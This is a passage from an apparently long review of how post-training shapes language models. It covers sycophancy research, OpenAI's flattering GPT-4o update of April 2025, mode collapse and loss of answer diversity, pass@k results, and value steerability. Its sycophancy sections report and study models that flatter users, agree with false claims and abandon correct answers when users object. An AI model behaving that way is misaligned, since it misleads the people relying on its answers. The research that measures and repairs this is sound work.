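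Yao and colleagues applied these measures to 13 model versions from five families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Claims in the prompt already influenced every base model, and a professor's claim had more influence than one from a source described as unreliable. Post-training changed the size of these effects but not the ranking of sources by influence. However, when the user objected without offering a reason or another answer, base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version gave them up more often than its base model did, even when both had held them equally firmly. If the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, since a model weighing evidence should give up firmly held answers less often.

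*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) follows three open models through training and argues that the preference stage is not the main reason models agree with users who are wrong. The researchers measured how often a model replaced a right answer with a wrong one after a user objected, how often it matched a user's opinion on Perez and colleagues' questions, and how readily it validated users who asked for advice.

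| Test and model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer: SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Gives up a right answer: Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Gives up a right answer: Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Matches the user's opinion: SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
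| Matches the user's opinion: Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Matches the user's opinion: Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy: SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social sycophancy: Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social sycophancy: Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues point out that the instruction-tuned models already had at least 92% of the score they had after preference training. For the opinion questions, that figure somewhat overstates how much sycophancy was already present, because a model that ignores the user would score about 50%. If we count only the excess over 50%, Tülu 3 had 83% of its later sycophancy after instruction tuning, and Olmo 3 had 68%. The social scores count emotional validation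 and indirect advice as sycophancy, though both are sometimes appropriate. Some of the jump after instruction tuning may come from learning an assistant's ordinary politeness.

In the study by Yang and colleagues, base models gave up correct answers more often than instruction-tuned ones. This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, but the two studies used different methods. Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful objections, including arguments and citations, which give a base model new text to follow, and a language model judged the free-form replies. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection, which gives a base model no such text, and mostly read the answers from the model's probabilities.

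Other evidence points to preference training in at least one of these models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed high afterwards. Training only on the DPO pairs based on GPT's judgements reproduced less than half of that increase. Training only on the pairs of strong and weak models' responses made Olmo 3 more sycophantic than the full dataset had. Yang and colleagues also found that Olmo 3's sycophancy increased at the DPO stage on all three of their tests, though by much less.

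To test the explanation, the researchers trained 15 models with DPO on responses from different pairs of teachers. Each model's sycophancy closely followed the logarithm of the chosen teacher's sycophancy rate divided by the rejected teacher's. If the chosen responses come from a stronger teacher that is also more sycophantic, DPO can pass on that difference even when the responses have nothing to do with agreement. Preference training can then add sycophancy even if no human labeller preferred it.

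Automated judges can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to favour agreement. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, but the rules for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on rules that either emphasised each value or favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% with the emphasised values, 36.9% with their opposites and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The difference between the emphasised values and their opposites had grown steadily during training. For 20 values chosen at random, the difference was sometimes in the opposite direction.

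Sycophancy has sources other than RLHF, and RLHF does not always increase it. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes before reinforcement learning began, and that both increased during it. Best-of-N selection with the same reward model made another model repeat users' mistakes less often.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become too flattering. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports OpenAI's explanation that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This new reward signal weakened the influence of other reward models that had kept sycophancy in check.

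An invented example shows how changing the reward weights can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose that agreeing with the user scores 1 point on thumbs-up feedback and loses 1 point on an accuracy reward, and that 30% of the reference model's responses agree. With β at 5, the ideal policy agrees 14% of the time if the feedback gets 40% of the total weight. Raising that weight to 60% makes it agree 54% of the time, although neither reward has changed.

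OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before release. It had told its expert testers to look at tone and style but had not explicitly told them to check for sycophancy. Some of them felt the model was slightly "off", but people responded well to the update in A/B tests, which compare versions on real users, and OpenAI released it. A few days later, it restored an earlier version.

OpenAI published a short explanation and then, on 2 May 2025, a fuller one called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, called the first "relatively thin" but welcomed the second for its detail on how the company makes and tests updates. According to the summary on Longterm Wiki, OpenAI promised to revise its training objectives, improve its evaluations and test more aggressively for approval-seeking. Outsiders can't repeat the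 training to check the company's account of its own mistake, but the account fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, since the people pressing the feedback buttons had also written the prompts.

### Why users don't correct it

User ratings are a poor defence against sycophancy because people can like responses that serve them badly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint of work later published in *Science*, participants discussed personal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. They also rated its responses more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. An exploratory analysis found that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain part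 of the effect.

The experiment shows how sycophantic advice affects people, but not which stage of training makes models sycophantic. It suggests that a developer who selects models by user satisfaction may also select for sycophancy, whatever its source.

### Recent models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages from invented users who made invalid, contested or unverifiable claims. The rate of inappropriate agreement varied widely across models, from 0.18% to 47.88%. On average, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of users who seemed closed to disagreement, but with only 14.0% of those who seemed open to it.

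Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the average rate of sycophancy by 7 percentage points. The rate rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. When 32,000 tokens of unrelated technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the profile added only 3.9 points. The users and profiles were synthetic, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are, not how often people meet the problem in practice. They also show that a developer can make a product more sycophantic by adding a memory feature, without any further training.

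### Repairs and needless disagreement

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop RLHF from increasing sycophancy. When the user's position is false, they subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with it:

λ = max( 0, (1/β) × ln( m₁ / m₀ ) )

As before, m₁ and m₀ are averages of exp(β × r), here among agreeing and correcting responses respectively. If every agreeing response scores 0.4 points more than every correction, λ is 0.4 and agreeing loses its advantage. If corrections already do better, λ is zero and the reward stays the same. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference model.

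The penalty prevents an increase in sycophancy but doesn't remove what was already there. If the reference model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, the corrected policy may do so too. The open models above acquired much of their sycophancy before preference training. Developers would also need a program that detects agreement and a way to know when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

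Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler fix. Before the reward model scored a response, they added an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. Selecting responses with this modified reward model produced less sycophancy than using the original, but left much room for improvement. In their hardest test, they drew 4,096 responses per misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic. The original reward model selected a sycophantic response for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions, compared with 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred truthful responses.

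Attempts to fix this agreement can also make a model dispute true claims. Penalizing all agreement would do this, so Shapira and colleagues penalize it only when the user is wrong. Many tests would miss the problem. The messages in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test contain no claims marked as valid, so a model could improve its score by objecting to everything. Likewise, a model that never changes its answer would keep its right answers but also reject valid corrections.

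Some existing tests could detect this. Yao and colleagues include some suggestions that name the right answer and others that name a wrong one. SycEval, which Yang and colleagues used to test objections, counts answers that change from wrong to right separately from those that change from right to wrong. A successful fix would reduce changes from right to wrong without making the model less likely to accept a valid correction.

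## Do post-trained models give less varied answers?

Post-trained models usually give less varied answers than the base models they came from. A reader can spot excess length or agreement in a single response, but has to compare several answers to the same prompt to notice a loss of variety. Researchers call a large loss diversity collapse or mode collapse (a mode is a peak in a distribution). They disagree about its causes. They also disagree about how much of the lost variety was worth having, since base models' responses differ partly because many of them are bad.

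### The first reports

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there was no one answer, and it often gave its chosen token a probability above 99%. When janus edited the middle of such a response, the model usually returned to the same ending, once word for word.

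Requests for a random integer between 0 and 100 gave a similar result. The base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. The instruction-following model gave 97 a much higher probability than other numbers. With other wordings, a different number was the most likely, at between 10% and 70%. However, when the prompt imitated a Python interpreter, the instruction-following model spread its probability more evenly than the base model.

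Some readers suggested raising the temperature, a sampling setting that flattens the next-token probabilities when it is above 1. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and 1.9 soon produced nonsense. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 99.9% and a thousand others share the rest equally. At 1.4 the others get about 5% between them, and at 1.9 they get 41%. Temperature raises the probability of all these tokens, whether they make sense or not, so it can't single out the reasonable alternatives that training has suppressed.

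The post's original title attributed the collapse to RLHF, but janus later learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. A reader's comment under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* describes the method as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model responses that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Supervised training can therefore produce a collapsed model. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly, because the rated responses came from earlier post-trained models, some of which may have been trained with RLHF. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that text-davinci-002 was more collapsed than RLHF models, and that some RLHF models had more spread-out next-token probabilities than the base model.

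### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran a more controlled comparison using 7-billion-parameter Llama models. They used SFT to train one model to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it further with PPO. They also tested best-of-16 selection from the SFT model, and repeated the comparison with existing models that followed general instructions. GPT-4 judged the responses.

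RLHF beat SFT on familiar inputs and on new ones, such as news articles for the models trained on Reddit posts. Its advantage was clearest on the hardest new inputs, which were instructions with several dependent steps. Quality also fell less under RLHF than under SFT when moving from familiar inputs to these. On easier new inputs, quality fell by about the same amount under both methods, or slightly more under RLHF.

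The researchers measured variety by sampling 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. Best-of-16 used the same reward model but didn't make summaries of different posts more alike, so the reward model alone can't explain that similarity across posts. A measure of logical contradiction between summaries showed no meaningful difference.

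The finding covers only summarisation. Initial tests on general instructions showed no clear difference, perhaps because the measures suit short texts. The comparison also uses the SFT model as its baseline, so it doesn't measure any loss of variety during SFT itself.

Kirk and colleagues found that a heavier KL penalty lowered both quality and variety, though they had expected it to preserve variety. In theory, a heavy enough penalty should make the policy match the SFT model, including its variety. The result therefore probably comes from how PPO behaves in practice, and it is a reason not to rely on the penalty to control variety.

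### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked output diversity across the stages of post-training in 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The versions come from three lines of training that share a base model.

The Think line learned to write out its reasoning before answering. Its SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning traces and answers from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Instruct line started from Think's SFT version and went through SFT again, on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces from a wider range of sources. It then had its own DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, in six versions with different rewards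 or lengths of training.

The researchers drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, which included summarisation, programming, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They removed any reasoning traces and compared the final answers. Their main measure turns each response into a vector that represents its meaning:

semantic diversity = average over all pairs of (1 − cosine similarity)

They also used the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different responses. If 16 responses consisted of two unrelated answers, each repeated eight times, the semantic diversity would be 0.53 and the Vendi score 2. They measured lexical diversity by counting distinct sequences of up to five words and adjusting for length, and they also checked whether responses contradicted one another.

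The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct were trained with the same three methods but lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep early loss to its two teachers, whose answers were too alike. Instruct's SFT stage began from Think's narrowed version, so its figure for that stage needs to be read with care. Instruct's broader data recovered a median of 40% of the variety Think had lost. DPO then removed more from Instruct, which had more left to lose, and the two lines finished at a similar level. The data affected the timing of the loss much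 more than its final size.

The RL-Zero versions kept their variety but were less accurate, solving 50–61% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Diversity also depended on the type of reward. Rewards for following explicit constraints preserved 99% of the base model's diversity, while rewards for passing code tests preserved 88%. Reinforcement learning can reduce variety when it follows other training stages. On GSM8K, Instruct's reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

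Lexical diversity stayed stable or rose during training. In Think's stories, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a developer who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that the stories had become more varied. However, the reinforcement learning stage made wording more uniform on nearly all tasks, which matches what Kirk and colleagues saw in summaries.

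To test whether writing out the reasoning caused the narrowing, the researchers gave the Think models an empty reasoning section so that they would skip it. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval, a programming test, but the answers became no more varied on nearly all tasks. One exception was stories, where semantic diversity rose slightly, by 0.046. The narrowing therefore lies in the trained weights. The test doesn't show whether a model trained on the same answers without reasoning traces would have narrowed as much.

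All the responses were sampled at a temperature of 0.6. The recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, so the gap between the base model and the trained models is probably wider in ordinary use.

### How much of the lost variety was useful?

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that post-training removes little of value from answers to open-ended questions. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial questions and 50 broader requests for information or advice. For each question they drew five responses and measured the share of words that pairs of responses had in common. The overlap rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model on the controversial questions, and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the others. GPT-4 also rated the chat model's responses to the controversial questions as more helpful, with an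 average of 4.8 out of 5, compared with 2.2 for the base model.

Lake and colleagues then looked for useful information in the base model's responses that the chat model's lacked. GPT-4 rated how much of each base response the chat response covered, and the base responses with the most uncovered content were mostly unhelpful. On the controversial questions, the base model usually argued for yes or no, and different samples took different sides. The chat model usually presented both sides in every response. They call this a shift from distributional pluralism, where the views are spread over many responses, to Overton pluralism, where one response contains the range of reasonable views.

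Their own figures suggest that models can also become repetitive without packing more views into each response. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most repetitive responses to the controversial questions, with an overlap of 0.45, although its responses were less than a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's.

Lake and colleagues also tried to reproduce the chat model's responses by prompting alone, using the base model. On the broader questions, the closest of five base responses had an overlap of 0.33 with a chat response, almost the same as the average overlap between two chat responses (0.34). On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. They conclude that post-training brings out behaviour the base model already has.

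The best-matching prompts, however, included summaries of the responses the base model was supposed to match. Taking the closest of five also favours the base model, because the other figure is an average. The experiment shows that a base model can write like a chat model when told what to include. It can't show whether the chat model still gives the variety of good answers that the base model would have given.

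Karouzos and colleagues tested this on six tasks with checkable answers, by comparing the fall in diversity among all responses with the fall among correct ones:

share of real narrowing = fall among correct responses / fall among all responses

Suppose training reduces diversity from 0.40 to 0.15 among all responses and from 0.30 to 0.14 among correct ones. Diversity then falls by 0.25 overall and by 0.16 among correct responses, so 64% of the loss is a real narrowing of correct answers and the rest comes from removing errors.

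| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.4% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (programs) | under 10% |

Quality control accounts for most of the loss of variety in programming, less than half in mathematics, and only a sixth in following precise instructions. Lake and colleagues' explanation is therefore correct for some tasks but insufficient for others. Even the programming figures may be too low, because when Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs instead of their embeddings, Think's solutions looked much more uniform than the base model's.

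The split doesn't test the claim about combining information. A response to a controversial question can present several positions, so a reader may lose nothing if every response presents the same ones. But a short story can't contain the other stories the model might have told, and a proof usually follows one method. In those cases, a single response can't make up for the lost variety between responses. The next section covers whether the remaining answers still represent different people's values.

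### Why training narrows the distribution

Narrow training data is the simplest cause of less varied answers. SFT trains a model to reproduce the mix of answers in its demonstrations, so if those come from two teachers with similar habits, the model learns little variety.

Raters may also prefer text that sounds familiar. Suppose their taste adds a term α × ln π_ref(y) to the reward, so that responses the reference model finds more probable score higher. The reweighting formula then makes the ideal policy proportional to

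π_ref(y)^(1 + αβ)

apart from the effect of quality. If three equally good responses start with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and αβ is 2, they end with about 89%, 11% and 0.4%. The raters need no dislike of the rarer responses. A slight taste for the typical is enough when optimisation is strong. This would act rather like a lower temperature on whole responses, so it doesn't readily explain text-davinci-002, which failed to recover when janus raised the temperature.

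The third cause is the objective itself. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that the policy that best satisfies the RLHF objective often puts nearly all its probability on one kind of response, so collapse can result from optimizing the objective successfully.

One reason is the same exponential reweighting that enlarges other small biases. If a model chooses evenly among the 101 integers from 0 to 100, and a reward model scores 97 0.05 points above the rest, which corresponds to a 51% preference among labellers, then the ideal policy at β = 100 answers 97 about 60% of the time. A reward for individual responses also can't favour an even spread of numbers, because no single number is more random than another.

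Equal rewards don't restore variety either. If two correct solutions both score 1, the ideal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them, so a solution that was 50 times as common as the other stays 50 times as common, however weak the KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues add that replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one doesn't solve the problem, because this also changes the distribution that training aims for.

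Equal rewards explain why reinforcement learning doesn't add variety, but not why variety among correct answers should fall below the reference model's, since the ratios between those answers' probabilities should stay the same. Sampling probably contributes to the drop. In GRPO with groups of eight responses, a correct method with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of the groups. Training then repeatedly reinforces the common methods, which can take probability from the rare one.

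*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which favours a few outcomes, while the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure. Karouzos and colleagues suggest instead that dropping the penalty lets a policy rediscover responses that SFT and DPO had suppressed. Their evidence is weak, because reinforcement learning without a penalty raised Think's diversity by 4 points but lowered Instruct's by 5.

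Disagreements about which training stage reduces variety may also come from measuring different things. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished responses, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. The early forum posts were mostly about token probabilities, while Kirk et al. and Karouzos et al. compared finished responses.

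### Creative work

Post-training can improve the quality of stories while making them less varied. On Karouzos and colleagues' writing task, the base model's 16 stories per prompt had a Vendi score of 6.9, while those from the Think and Instruct models scored about 2.6. A language model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Someone who asks for one story is better off with the trained model, but the loss of variety affects writers who want several different ideas and people who read many stories from the same model.

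Instruction-tuned models can give less varied answers than base models even when asked for variety. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), base and instruction-tuned models from several families wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". The tuned models' stories were substantially less varied in meaning, even when the models brainstormed ideas first or were told to write several different stories in one response. Larger tuned models were generally less varied than smaller ones. One exception was Llama, whose variety stayed roughly constant across model sizes when it wrote several stories at once.

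People who use these models may also produce less varied work. Karouzos and colleagues cite studies in which co-writing with a post-trained model reduced the variety of the content, and people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with more similar ideas.

### Repeated sampling

Variety also matters in majority voting, where a program tries a problem many times and takes the most common answer. On GSM8K, voting over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. Think started at 93% and had little room to improve, so a comparison at equal accuracy is more informative. On algebra problems, a version of RL-Zero and the Think model without reasoning both solved about 49% on the first attempt. RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

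Voting can also lower accuracy. It did so for every model on TruthfulQA, because the questions are based on common misconceptions and the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

A different measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Reinforcement learning can raise average pass@1 but lower average pass@k when k is large. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@100 falls from about 93% to 50%.

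| Attempts (k) | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of crossing on several mathematics benchmarks. Models trained with verifiable rewards did better with few attempts, but their base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On this evidence, reinforcement learning made the models generally more reliable at problems their base models could already solve, but left them unable to solve some of those problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems like the second one above, which the base model solves only occasionally.

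Lucky answers can inflate pass@k when k is large. If wrong reasoning leads to the right number once in 100 attempts, pass@256 is still 92%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, reinforcement learning improved results at every k. Part of the base models' advantage at large k may have been guesswork, although the stricter score depends on reliable checking of the reasoning.

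In other studies, the outcome varies with the training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning after SFT raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32, while reinforcement learning directly on the base model raised both. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yue and colleagues, who also trained base models directly on mathematics, because the base model may overtake the trained one only after more than 32 attempts. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), which allows 256 attempts, ordinary training improved results little and sometimes worsened them, but a curriculum built around the limits of the model's ability made more problems solvable.

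The effect also depends on the task. In factual recall, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that trained models clearly outperformed base models up to 64 attempts, and that the gap narrowed towards 256. It concludes that training mainly makes facts the model already knows easier to retrieve. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found the opposite pattern in one category of tool-use tasks, where the trained model was slightly behind the base model at one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) and four points ahead at 64. The paper says the base model couldn't solve the extra problems with any number of attempts, but a test of 64 attempts can't establish that.

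These results support the claim that a common reinforcement learning recipe, applied to mathematics, can lose solutions the base model would eventually have found, but not a general rule that reinforcement learning only changes how often a model produces answers the base model could already give. How much the loss matters depends on the use. A high pass@k helps only if something, such as a test suite or a proof checker, can pick out the correct attempt and somebody is willing to pay for hundreds of attempts. A user who reads one answer benefits from the trained model's higher pass@1.

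### Repairs

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward so that the ideal policy covers every good response. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), chooses a good response z that the reference model already finds probable and raises the reward of rarer good responses to compensate for their low starting probability:

new reward for y = r(z) + (1/β) × ln( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

In the earlier example, three correct responses started with probabilities of 50%, 9% and 1%, and ordinary reinforcement learning took them to about 83%, 15% and 2%. If β is 10 and each correct response earns a reward of 1, MARA leaves the first response's reward at 1 and raises the others to 1.17 and 1.39, so each ends up with a probability of one third. Bad responses keep their ordinary reward.

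The paper reports that MARA increases variety without loss of quality, both in language models, on tasks with and without verifiable rewards, and in a model that designs molecules. The method depends on rewards that correctly identify good responses. If a reward model mistakenly gives a high score to a rare bad response, MARA will make that response as common as the good ones.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. Rare successes then count for more, and the policy converges to probabilities proportional to reward. Two outcomes with rewards of 2 and 1 would have probabilities of two thirds and one third. Ordinary reward maximisation without a penalty would drop the second outcome.

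Developers can also broaden the training data, which needs no new algorithm. Karouzos and colleagues advise against relying on one or two teacher models where variety matters. Broader data can partly reverse a collapse, as Instruct showed by recovering 40% of the variety that Think had lost. But DPO and reinforcement learning later removed all of that gain. Instruct finished with 34% of the base model's variety, less than the 38% Think had left after SFT, so developers would have to protect variety at those later stages too.

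## Can a trained model still adopt a view it was trained against?

A model can favour one view when the prompt leaves the choice open and still argue for the opposite view when a user asks for it. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products by default, but should offer a different one once it learns the user is vegan. They distinguish default collapse, in which responses to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective, from steerability loss, in which a model gets worse at taking another perspective on request, and either can happen without the other.

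### Whose views appear by default

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys to each model, read off the probabilities of the answer letters, and scored how closely these matched the answers of 60 demographic groups:

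similarity = average over questions of [ 1 − distance / (number of options − 1) ]

The distance measures how far probability must move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers one step away scores 0.67, and one that always answers at the far end scores 0.

| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (after RLHF) |
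|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Similarity fell for every group in the table, but it fell least for liberals, who became the best match among the political groups. It fell partly because the model's answers became less varied. People within a real group disagree with each other, while text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 99%. Its answers came close to the most common view among liberals and moderates. For example, they showed 99% approval of Joe Biden.

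OpenAI's post-trained models best matched groups that resemble the labellers described in the InstructGPT paper, but Santurkar and colleagues point out that the data and workers behind OpenAI's commercial models are not public. AI21's model tuned on human feedback resembled the same groups as the base models did, so such tuning doesn't always cause this shift.

They also told the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. Most models moved closer to the requested group, but by a similar amount for every group, so they still matched some groups better than others. After steering, this difference was smallest for text-davinci-002, a post-trained model, so the test gives no sign that post-training made steering harder.

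### Where the default comes from

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reports that instruction tuning largely determines the views a model expresses by default. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, asked successive checkpoints 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and had GPT-4o classify each response as supporting, neutral or opposing.

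The effect of training depended heavily on the dataset. On immigration, training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the share of neutral responses by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, raised the share of supportive responses by 15 points and barely changed the share of neutral ones. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions.

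Further training on two standard preference datasets had smaller effects. With one algorithm, support on climate change still rose by 27 points, so Bhatia and colleagues' description of the effects as minimal is too strong for some cases. They attribute the generally small effects to the data, in which the chosen and rejected responses usually differed in style but took much the same stance.

To test this, researchers built 9,453 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it. Training on these pairs with DPO strongly reinforced a stance the model already favoured and moved the model partway towards a stance it did not favour. PPO barely changed the model's stance at the ordinary KL penalty but changed it more when the penalty was weaker.

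### Learning a perspective from examples

A user can also give a model examples of a perspective instead of naming it. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on more than 90 tasks. In many of them, the prompt contains several of one person's survey answers or ratings, and the model has to predict the next one.

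Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, which also had worked examples in the prompt, it lowered accuracy in 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8. The tuned models could therefore still use examples to work out what a task required, but were worse at using them to depart from their usual answers.

The probabilities changed more than the accuracy. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to a survey of values, accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4%, but the average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. That loss increase is equivalent to lowering the probability of the person's actual answer from 22% to 2%.

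Sorensen and colleagues then trained the base models on sequences of examples from the same person or source, so that each example helped to predict the next. On new tasks, the trained models matched the base models' accuracy in 10 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons, exceeded it in 3 and fell below it in 2. Post-training can therefore preserve this kind of steerability, at least when the training data requires it. But comparing released models can't show which part of their ordinary post-training reduced steerability, because many parts of the training changed at once.

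### Training towards one side of a disagreement

Dierking and colleagues isolated one possible cause by training models to favour one side of a disagreement about values. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two actions that express opposite ends, or poles, of one of six dimensions from cross-cultural psychology.

| Dimension | One pole | Opposite pole |
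|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Equal say, questioning authority | Deference to leaders |
| Individualism | Loyalty to the group | Personal choice |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Flexibility | Clear plans and structure |
| Achievement | Care and quality of life | Competition and status |
| Time orientation | Past and present commitments | Future benefits |
| Indulgence | Restraint | Freedom to enjoy life |

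For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each pole, for 12 runs per model and setting. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. Training covered 1,417 questions. The other 1,536 included every question about work and family, so the tests covered two topics absent from training.

The researchers measured three things, using the model's probabilities for the answer letters, averaged over both orders of the options:

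- **Default:** With a neutral prompt, how often does the model prefer the answer at the trained pole?
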